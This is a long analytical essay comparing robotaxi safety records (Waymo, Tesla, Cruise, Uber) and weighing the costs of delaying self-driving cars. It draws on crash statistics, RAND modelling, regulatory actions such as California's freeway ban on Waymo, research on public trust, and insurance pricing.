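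The weighting may matter more. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human baseline in San Francisco, but only 65 per cent fewer in Los Angeles. Its cars did slightly better in San Francisco, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 0.86 in Los Angeles, but most of the gap comes from the human baseline, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers. Companies have had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so IIHS researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless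 miles. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo had 4 per cent more crashes. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost exactly what Waymo reports.

The human figures in both comparisons include drunk drivers and old vehicles, so neither shows that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The comparisons don't cover snow, or freeways in Waymo's case. They also can't show much about deaths, because at the American average of about one per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than three over the distance Waymo has covered.

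The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Better software can prevent only some of these, because the self-driving car is usually the one in front. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at the more serious rear-end crashes of several companies and found that their cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead.

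### Waymo's growth

According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, so rides doubled about every five months. In September 2026 it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, which was 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Waymo has 13 operating areas across the country, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Five of them offered freeway trips until November, when California banned such trips and Waymo paused them nationwide.

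A rise of 50 per cent in a year is still fast, but much slower than doubling every five months. Over the whole third quarter, rides in California were 3 per cent lower than in the second, partly because an earlier freeway pause lasted until the end of July. Waymo's cars drove 18 per cent more miles, but 47.9 per cent of their miles had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand or Waymo may be preparing cars for new areas.

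If Waymo's fleet has outgrown demand, more safety work won't help the company much in the places it already serves, unless that work also attracts riders. It could still help Waymo a great deal in expanding to new places.

### Tesla's different route

In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but the service didn't open until June 2025, in Austin. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) describes a fleet of about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor. Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026.

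On September 3, 2026, Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into service in Austin. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and Tesla did so for the Cybercab. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data behind the certification, including how far it relied on treating some standards as not applying to such a car. The estimated number of vehicles is 1,000.

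GM had tried a more cautious route with the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel that it built for Cruise. It asked NHTSA in 2022 for an exemption from some of the standards and was still waiting when it shelved the vehicle in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. Tesla's approach got its car onto the road immediately, though NHTSA can still order a recall if it decides that the certification was wrong.

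Tesla has also grown quickly. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reports a fleet of more than 1,300 vehicles by December 2026 and a total of 10 million miles, a distance that took Waymo ten years. But Tesla hasn't said whether the total includes miles with a monitor aboard. At the Cybercab launch, it had announced one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). To have driven all 10 million without monitors, it would have had to more than triple its daily mileage after September.

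Tesla's crash record is harder to judge than Waymo's. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim the company made in July. But *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the company, counts 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025 in Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Of those crashes, 24 happened without a monitor, including three a month from May to July, so Tesla must have considered several of them not notable. A remote operator was driving the car in five of the 43.

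Tesla's driverless fleet had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, or about 12 per million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 18. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter, and the state counts any contact, while the federal rules now leave out many minor bumps. So Tesla's cars probably crash more often than Waymo's, although the two fleets drive in different cities.

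Tesla's driverless crash rate seems to have halved, from 9 crashes over roughly the first 400,000 or 500,000 miles to 15 over the next 1.5 million. Motorhead also argues that the robotaxis are getting worse, because driverless crashes rose from 3 in July to 9 in August and 6 in September, but driverless mileage rose faster than crashes did.

Comparisons with human drivers are even less reliable. According to an early one in Fortune (2026), Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles with safety monitors aboard, eight times the human rate. But the mileage was an estimate, and robotaxi companies report minor crashes that people often don't. Injury crashes would be a better measure, but they are too rare, since Waymo's cars would be expected to have only one or two over 2 million miles.

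The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 mph, and the two that injured someone happened during high-speed tests with a driver aboard, according to *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno. Without the Cybercab's mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate. NHTSA is also considering a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools and offers three links to videos as evidence (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

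### Was it caution, money or a head start?

| Company | First driverless rides | Scale | Crash record | Interruptions and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | None | Test cars only | Killed a pedestrian in 2018 with an operator aboard | Nine months without testing; sold the unit in 2020 |
| Cruise | San Francisco, 2021 | 950 cars recalled in 2023 | Dragged a pedestrian in 2023; crash rate unknown | Lost its California driverless permit in October 2023; GM ended funding in December 2024 |
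| Waymo | Phoenix, open to the public in 2020 | 1.53 million California rides in September 2026 | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles | Paused freeway trips in 2026; still expanding |
| Tesla | Austin, January 2026 | Over 1,300 vehicles in December 2026 | About 12 crashes of any severity per million driverless miles | Federal audit open; still expanding |

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped companies in this industry succeed. Waymo's history is consistent with that. It opened a driverless service to the public before any of the others, is by far the biggest, and has never lost its permit to operate in California. Compared with these rivals, its caution doesn't seem to have slowed it much on any of the three measures of speed, though it might have launched sooner if it had been less cautious.

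But Waymo also started first. Google began the project in 2009, four years before Cruise existed and about six before Uber set up its own unit. Cruise took about eight years to reach driverless rides, and Waymo took eleven to open its service to the public. By that measure, Cruise was faster until October 2023, although it could hire people and copy ideas from a field that Google had spent years building.

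The head start also doesn't explain why Waymo pulled so far ahead afterwards. In May 2023 it was still giving only 10,000 rides a week, and most of its growth came after Cruise had stopped. Taking over Cruise's customers could account for some of the growth in San Francisco, but not for the growth in Los Angeles, where Cruise had no service to replace.

Money is a better rival explanation, though the companies differed less in how much they spent than in how much their owners could afford to lose. Waymo raised about $11 billion in three rounds between 2020 and 2024, on top of what Google had already spent, and Cruise lost more than $10 billion. But in 2024 Waymo's owner, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion, while Cruise's owner, GM, made about $6 billion. Alphabet could have paid for a year without fares much more easily than GM could, and it could also pay for years of testing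 before there were any fares. If Waymo had dragged a pedestrian in 2023, it might well have survived. Caution may have kept Waymo out of that situation, but Waymo could afford to be so cautious because of Alphabet's money.

We also risk circular reasoning if we call Waymo careful because it has had few bad crashes, and then credit its care for that record. To avoid this, we need evidence of how careful each company was that doesn't depend on how things turned out. Federal investigators provided that for Uber by documenting the missing safety plan and the smaller crews, but nobody has done the same for Cruise.

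Crash rates don't provide the missing evidence. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars between 2021 and 2024 and 89 involving Waymo's, but it couldn't calculate a rate for Cruise because only Waymo supplied its driverless mileage. Driverless crashes are also hard to count because the companies report them differently. Waymo's federal reports list no operator for a driverless car, while Cruise's list a remote one. Jang found that searching the 2021–2024 reports for cars with no operator returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

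Uber's nine lost months are strong evidence that carelessness slows a company down. Cruise's suspension is fairly strong evidence too, if safety work includes telling regulators the truth about a crash. The evidence that extra care made Waymo grow faster is weaker, because Waymo also had the earliest start and the richest owner.

Tesla comes closest to testing the opposite approach. It has published little about how it decides that its software is safe, and its cars seem to crash more often than Waymo's, but it went from a dozen vehicles to over 1,300 in about 18 months. Most of those vehicles are in Texas and Florida, where companies face fewer restrictions and weak evidence of safety has so far done little to slow Tesla down. In California, Waymo can sell driverless rides and Tesla can't, probably partly because its evidence of safety is weak.

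It's also too early to know how often Tesla's cars will cause a severe injury, or what regulators in Texas would do about one. Cruise had driven more than 5 million miles before it first injured a pedestrian, and by the end of September Tesla had driven fewer than 2 million without a monitor.

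## What is lost by waiting for safer self-driving cars?

About 40,000 people a year die in crashes on American roads, and nearly all of those crashes involve a human driver. If self-driving cars crash less than people do, delaying them means more people die, even when developers use the time to make the cars safer. In the best-known estimate, RAND, a nonprofit research institute, found that waiting could lead to more than half a million additional deaths.

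### Launching at 10 per cent safer

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared two policies. One lets companies sell self-driving cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The other makes companies wait until the cars are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

The basic calculation is simple. Suppose people travel M miles a year and self-driving cars cover a share s of those miles. Human drivers cause h deaths per mile and self-driving cars cause a. Leaving out some refinements, the number of deaths in a year is

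M × [(1 − s)h + sa]

and the cars save Ms(h − a) lives. If human drivers alone would cause 40,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10 per cent safer and cover 1 per cent of all miles save 40 lives. Cars that are 90 per cent safer and cover 80 per cent of miles save 28,800. So an early launch does little good in its first years. Nearly all of the benefit comes later, and only if launching early makes the cars spread or improve sooner.

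Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast self-driving cars would become safer. Launching early saved more lives than waiting in most scenarios in the short term, and in all of them in the long term.

| | Launch when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
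| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars take 15 years to become nearly perfect, while the delayed cars take 20 because they learn more slowly with so few of them on the road. Those five years explain only part of the gap, because people also need decades to replace their cars and can't start until 2040 under the waiting policy.

The model's user supplies all of these dates. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) say that the model doesn't predict how fast self-driving cars will spread or improve. The 500 scenarios therefore show that the result holds under many combinations of assumptions, but all 500 could share the same mistake.

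The most important assumption is that cars improve mainly through wide use. Kalra and Groves found that waiting costs little if cars can improve quickly without it, but they thought this implausible. The model also has no link between crashes and adoption, so an early crash doesn't put off later buyers unless the user enters a slower spread by hand. Kalra took that danger seriously. She told RAND that a backlash against a single crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and that the right time to launch was probably somewhere between slightly safer and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and said this had no influence on the work.)

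### Proof can take longer than improvement

A rule that cars must be 10 per cent safer is useful only if someone can check whether they are. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far test cars would have to drive to show this. In the shortest test, described earlier, the cars must drive without a death for a distance that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing without one. That distance is about 3 divided by the human death rate (1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013), or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover it.

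That assumes nobody dies during the test. A single death would lengthen the test to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is better than human drivers, not just no worse, takes far longer.

| What the test has to show | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries | Miles, for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
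| Better than human drivers, if the car is in fact 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths, and self-driving cars that are 20 per cent safer would cause about 99. Chance could easily raise or lower the self-driving total by 10, so a much shorter test wouldn't reliably show the difference. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer, the test would have to cover 215 billion miles.

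A regulator who requires cars to complete 275 million miles without a death before launch is in effect choosing to wait for nearly perfect cars. A car that is 10 per cent safer than a human driver has a 7 per cent chance of passing this test, compared with 5 per cent for a car that is no safer and 74 per cent for one that is 90 per cent safer.

Engineers will replace the software many times during 12 years of testing, and miles driven by an old version are weak evidence about a new one. The human death rate also changes. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and has fallen since.

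Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations and pilot schemes, and that governments should write rules they can revise as evidence arrives. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, prefer to rely on the industry's own safety standards, which require a developer to look for hazards and deal with them before launch. Other safety-critical industries work this way, but American law doesn't require carmakers to. Koopman and Widen also distrust forecasts that treat crashes as independent events, because all the cars in a fleet run the same software, and a faulty update or a citywide power cut could cause many crashes at once.

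Early crash figures can mislead in other ways. In *Autonomous Now*, a Manhattan Institute report published in July 2023, McGillis (2023) argued that each year of artificial delay exposed people to a higher risk of injury or death. The evidence included Cruise's own analysis, which suggested that its cars had 53 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers. About ten weeks later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street because its software mistook the person under the car for a minor side impact. Cruise's average may have been accurate, but nobody could have predicted this failure from it.

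The mileage problem has since become much less severe. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 test cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. By June 2026 its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the zero-death test. Waymo's published totals combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether it passed that test. But they include about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and a difference that large takes far fewer than 11 billion miles to detect. However, Waymo gathered most of this evidence after launching, which supports Kalra and Paddock's view that test-driving alone couldn't supply it beforehand.

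### How a year's delay adds up

In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, the writer Brad Templeton estimates that a one-year delay would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 extra deaths in the United States, a higher estimate than most. He assumes that self-driving cars start at 0.25 per cent of their eventual numbers and double every year, so that they reach full numbers in nine or ten years. If they start a year later, they reach full numbers about a year later, so the delay loses one full year of the benefit that the cars bring once they are everywhere.

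Suppose that benefit is 15,000 lives a year.

| Year | Share of eventual numbers, launching now | Share, launching a year later | Extra deaths from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0% | 38 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.5% | 75 |
| 5 | 4% | 2% | 300 |
| 7 | 16% | 8% | 1,200 |
| 9 | 64% | 32% | 4,800 |
| 10 | 100% | 64% | 5,400 |
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The extra deaths from the delay total 15,000. Only 75 occur in the first two years, and about two thirds occur in years 9 and 10, when the officials who imposed the delay may well have retired.

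Templeton considers an extreme case, a car that kills someone every million miles, about 80 times the human rate. In 100 million miles of testing it would kill 100 people. Once the technology matured, a fleet driving a trillion miles a year would kill about 2,000 people where human drivers would have killed 12,500, saving about 29 lives a day. The testing would therefore save more lives than it took if it brought the mature fleet forward by four days. Templeton doesn't recommend this. He wants companies to take risks that speed up development and avoid pointless ones, and he thought Waymo had probably been too cautious and Uber too careless.

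The weak point in Templeton's estimate is the claim that a late start means an equally late finish. Templeton admits that late starters might catch up, but thinks it unlikely. Kalra and Groves assume that they partly catch up. In the pair of scenarios above, launching 20 years late delays the 80 per cent mark by only 10 years. If half of every delay were made up like this, Templeton's estimate would fall by nearly half. It would fall further if automatic braking and similar features made human drivers safer in the meantime.

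The direct harm from a pause today would be much smaller. Waymo estimated in 2026 that its cars, then driving 4 million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that rate, stopping them all for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes. The harm would reach Templeton's thousands only if the pause also delayed later growth, and nobody could observe what that growth would have been without the pause.

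### Who may take the risk?

Adding up lives in this way treats the people who die in early crashes as interchangeable with those the cars save later. They are usually different people, and many of those who die never agreed to take part. Templeton points out that a car, unlike a drug, can kill someone who never chose to use it, such as a pedestrian crossing the street.

The engineer Philip Koopman thinks the most important ethical question about self-driving cars is who gets to decide when one may drive on public roads without a safety driver. In *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem*, Koopman (2022) imagines the head of a company whose investors will close it unless it demonstrates a driverless car by December 31. The company has no safety case. Its head guesses there is a one-in-six chance that someone will get hurt, and will lose about $1 billion if the company closes.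 A settlement with an injured person might cost a few million dollars. At $6 million, the expected cost of going ahead would be $1 million, a thousandth of the cost of waiting.

Koopman's objection would hold even if every number in the RAND model were right. The model compares deaths from early deployment with lives saved later, but the head of this company has no reason to make that comparison. Nobody else can check whether the car is 10 per cent safer or 10 per cent more dangerous than a human driver.

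One reader of Templeton's article complained that the people of Chandler, Arizona, never got a vote on whether engineers could send robots to make mistakes in their neighbourhood. Templeton replied that they elect the state government that sets the policy. That is a reasonable answer if the government has looked at the evidence and can stop the tests, but a poor one to Koopman's example, in which regulators have no influence on the decision.

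Who gets hurt also matters. Goodall, in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), argues that the public might reject cars that reduced deaths overall but killed more cyclists. Koopman and Widen agree, and add that a good average doesn't excuse negligence in a particular crash, just as someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". So far, Waymo's cars don't seem to have shifted risk to people outside them. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86 per cent fewer with cyclists.

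Even someone who cares only about the total number of deaths has a reason to be careful. If a year's delay leads to 10,000 to 20,000 deaths, so does a crash that sets the whole industry back by a year. By Templeton's arithmetic, the public reaction to an early death could lead to far more deaths than the crash. He expects the reaction to be worst if a car kills a child pedestrian.

After the two worst crashes so far, the backlash fell mainly on the company responsible. Uber stopped testing for nine months and Cruise lost its permit, but most of Waymo's growth came after Cruise had stopped. The model's omission of backlash is therefore less serious for the industry as a whole. That could change if a crash killed several people at once, or if the company responsible were the biggest one.

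### After 271 million miles

Waymo's cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and their total mileage is about what Americans drive in 45 minutes. This record contradicts Kalra and Groves's most important assumption, that cars were unlikely to become much safer without wide deployment. A company with enough money can evidently make large gains with a small fleet, at least on city streets in places without snow. Waymo still needed public roads to make those gains, so Templeton may be right that simulators and test tracks aren't enough.

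This weakens the case for selling cars that are barely safer than people, because such cars may not need millions of customers to improve, but it strengthens the case for quickly deploying cars that are already much safer. If a city with mild weather keeps Waymo out for another year, it will probably get slightly better cars, but its residents will spend that year riding with human drivers, who crash far more often.

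In 2017, Kalra and Groves compared a slightly safer self-driving car with a human driver. But if a new company launched such a car in a city where Waymo already operates, some of its passengers would otherwise have taken a Waymo, and the switch would probably increase their risk.

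## Does a good safety record win permission and passengers?

A good safety record helps a robotaxi company get permission to operate, but regulators can still restrict it over dangers that the record doesn't measure. The record's effect on passengers is less clear. People say they trust driverless taxis more when they see others using them, and they tend to judge the same accident more harshly when the car is driverless than when a human is driving.

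### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway trips to selected riders in November 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Waymo's filing with the federal regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six events in Phoenix, beginning in April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone or had given too much weight to avoiding another hazard.

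A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and the company paused freeway trips in every market. It recalled 3,871 cars and changed their software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow down when the car might be inside one. Freeway trips began returning on July 29, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Gizmodo quotes Waymo's statement that service would resume everywhere, "including areas with construction".

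On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

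Waymo then also paused freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. The freeway service had already lost ten weeks of its first year to the earlier pause, and the DMV has set no date for the service to resume.

### Why the crash record didn't settle it

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the DMV's finding with the company's overall record, which includes 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The finding and the record can both be right, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and so can't show how safe the cars are on the roads that the order covers.

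An average can also hide a rare danger until someone gets hurt. In May, Waymo told Fox Business that its cars passed through more than 10,000 construction zones a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). At that rate, they met about 380,000 zones between April 11 and May 18. The recall report lists 13 cases in that period in which a car wrongly entered a zone, or one in 29,000. The rate on freeways was presumably much higher, since most of those zones must have been on city streets. If one wrong entry in 50 killed a worker, the 13 cases in spring and the three in November would add up to 0.32 expected deaths. That is too few to show in Waymo's record, but the risk falls entirely on people standing in the road.

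The errors also came in batches, involving five cars on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 5. Because the cars all run the same software, if one drives through a gap in the cones, the next may well follow, and they could injure a whole road crew in one night.

The DMV had also seen earlier fixes fail. Its spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the finding was due to "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, and that the latest incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents". A narrower order that kept the cars away from known closures would have affected passengers less, but Waymo had tried something similar in April and it did not prevent the May entries.

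To get back on the freeway, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV hasn't published a threshold for "reliably". To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 10,000, Waymo would need them to pass about 30,000 closures without a mistake. That would take much less time than proving anything about deaths. But the calculation assumes that each pass is an independent test, and 100 cars passing the same cones on the same night are closer to one test than to 100.

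California has also begun to pay more attention to behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Since July 1, police have been able to issue "notices of noncompliance" to companies whose driverless cars break traffic laws, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The cars were previously exempt from tickets.

Waymo's safety record still seems to help it win permission from California's regulators. A company needs approval from the California DMV to deploy a driverless car, and separate permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. In August 2026, between the two freeway pauses, the commission let Waymo expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November the DMV let Waymo's service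 on city streets continue. The regulators seem to treat the record as good evidence of safety on the roads where Waymo earned it, but weak evidence of safety on other roads.

Even a company with a good safety record can wait a long time for permission. The DMV approved changes to Waymo's permit on November 21, 2025, according to a letter from Waymo to the commission, but the commission did not approve the expansion until almost nine months later.

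### Do statistics win passengers?

*From Trial to Deployment* (2025) reports a survey of roughly 300 people about driverless taxis already in service. About 66 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that the taxis are safe to use, and 5 per cent disagreed. Two thirds were willing to commute in one every day. More than 76 per cent said that seeing more people use the taxis increased their trust.

These answers probably overstate people's trust, because the statements were favourable to the taxis and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. People may also be wrong about why they trust something. But if widespread use does build trust, a company can win passengers by putting more cars on the road as well as by making them safer. That gives it a reason to launch early, which partly supports the view that safety work causes delay.

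Americans were much warier in April 2018, a few weeks after Uber's crash in Tempe. The motoring organisation AAA telephoned 1,014 adults, and techyes' *Self driving car crash consumer trust poll aaa* reports that 20 per cent of drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle and 7 per cent were unsure. Hardly any of them could have ridden in one, but the poll and the newer survey also differ in their questions and dates, so we can't attribute the newer survey's higher trust to experience with the taxis.

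An experiment could in principle show whether statistics change people's minds. In *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (2022), researchers gave participants either positive or negative facts and then asked how much they trusted the cars. Participants given the positive facts read that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes and that more than 35,000 Americans die on the roads each year. Those given the negative facts read that self-driving vehicles have 9.1 accidents per million miles, against 4.1 for human drivers, and more injuries per crash.

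Only the negative text gave a crash rate for self-driving cars. The positive one described how badly people drive and left the reader to assume that computers would do better. So the experiment can't show how people would respond to a record like Waymo's. A better test would give one group the crash statistics, a second group a free ride, a third both and a fourth neither. Surveying Waymo's passengers wouldn't work, because people who distrust the cars are less likely to ride in them.

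### Who gets the blame after an accident?

*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* describes experiments in which people judged simulated accidents. Each accident had the same causes and consequences whether a human or a computer was driving. In five of six scenarios, people blamed the autonomous vehicle more than the human driver and trusted it less. The pattern sharply reversed in the sixth scenario, and a follow-up experiment connected the reversal to how capable people thought the vehicle was. If the more common pattern holds outside the laboratory, a driverless car needs fewer accidents than a human driver to keep the same trust.

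People seem more forgiving of a self-driving car when a human also made a mistake. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reviews research by Awad and colleagues on accidents in which both the human and the machine erred. They thought the public might react too little to such cases. This may be because people can blame the human in the car, as in Tempe, where Uber's operator was watching television, but a driverless taxi has no operator aboard.

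An accident can also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The clearest evidence comes from ordinary cars. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019) found in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal damaged other German carmakers. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost about 105,000 American vehicle sales, worth $5.2 billion. Some customers switched from Volkswagen to these brands, but too few to offset the damage to the brands' reputations.

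Recalls can similarly hurt a carmaker's rivals. The American Marketing Association (2017) describes a study of online chatter after recalls by Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler. When concerns about a rival's model rose by 1 per cent, a brand lost $3.8 million in sales a month. The damage was more likely to spread if the brand in trouble dominated the market or came from the same country as the other brand.

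Robotaxi companies have so far suffered less from one another's accidents. Cruise's rivals were still dealing with the aftermath of its 2023 accident more than five months later, but Axios' *Robotaxi hopefuls work to overcome their rivals' sins* (2024) reports that Waymo planned to serve the public in four major cities by the end of the year. California's freeway order also applied only to Waymo. But if robotaxis follow the pattern of the recalls, a terrible crash by the dominant company, Waymo, would hurt its competitors more than Cruise's crash hurt Waymo.

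### What an insurer can learn from 25 million miles

Insurers can judge a robotaxi company by the claims that other people make against it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) discusses a 2024 study by Di Lillo and colleagues of 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Other people made nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, which were 88 and 92 per cent lower, respectively, than for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo still had 86 and 90 per cent fewer claims than people driving recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, so the difference wasn't mainly due to people driving older cars.

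The percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. The two actual injury claims show a clear reduction, but they are too few to price insurance precisely, because the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 99 per cent. An insurer who assumed 71 per cent would expect to pay about 30 times as many injury claims as one who assumed 99 per cent.

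Setting a price is harder still when a company enters a new city or changes its software, because the old claims came from different streets and, in effect, a different driver. Actuaries deal with thin data by mixing local experience with a wider average:

estimated rate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z is the credibility weight, which runs from 0 when there is no local data towards 1 when there is plenty. Jang applied a more elaborate version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, an average of 5.6 per million. The weights for the four cities ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. Suppose Waymo's rate in one city is 3 crashes per million miles. The simple formula gives an estimate of 4.4 with a weight of 0.46, and 5.3 with a weight of 0.12. In a new city, the insurer would have to use the average of 5.6.

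Jang tries to improve on this by giving more weight to cities with similar roads, traffic and pedestrians, but the benefit would be detectable only with data from about twelve cities. Until insurers have such data, good engineering will lower a company's premiums slowly. A careful newcomer has the most to lose, because it has no record of its own and an insurer may base its premiums on other companies' experience.

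### Objections that aren't about crashes

Some people oppose driverless vehicles for reasons other than safety, such as the threat to jobs. California has allowed robotaxis for years while keeping driverless heavy trucks off its roads, partly because of opposition from organised labour, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. Unions have repeatedly backed bills to restrict or ban the trucks, and the governor vetoed at least one. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would allow them. Better safety engineering won't win over drivers who expect to lose their jobs to the trucks, and it may even strengthen their opposition, since a safer truck is more likely to replace them.

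Congestion is a similar problem. Waymo's cars drive almost half their California miles empty, and a city worried about traffic could object to those miles even if the cars never hit anything.

Other complaints are about safety but don't appear in crash totals. Between July 2023 and December 2024, Austin recorded 73 complaints about robotaxis, 31 of them from fire and police officials, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). The city classed nearly 30 per cent of the incidents as near misses. Cruise accounted for 53 of the complaints and Waymo for 19, but without mileage figures for each company, these counts don't show which company's cars behaved better.

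How much local opposition matters depends on who issues the permits. In California, state agencies issue both permits, so a city can object but cannot refuse them. Waymo received its final approval for San Diego in August (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*).

### Promising less

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, told Sataua that passengers expect a driverless car to work perfectly, and that they shouldn't. He thinks companies would earn more trust if they were open about the technology's limits, including its dependence on remote staff who help when a car has trouble. "Under-promising and over-delivering always wins," he said. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be far safer than human drivers to expand.

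Koopman argues in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* that slogans such as "safety first" reduce trust in the long run. People may judge a company crash by crash, asking each time whether a human would have done better, and one embarrassing video can make the slogan look dishonest. A few months before its worst accident, Cruise said on its website that "Safety never takes a backseat". Koopman would prefer that companies find out what cities, passengers and other road users each require, commit to meeting those requirements, and publish the results. The results would include avoidable traffic violations that hurt nobody, so they would presumably have covered the construction zones that Waymo's crash totals omit. One reader replied that Koopman's proposed message was too long and sounded like "corporate speak", and that aviation uses "safety first" too.

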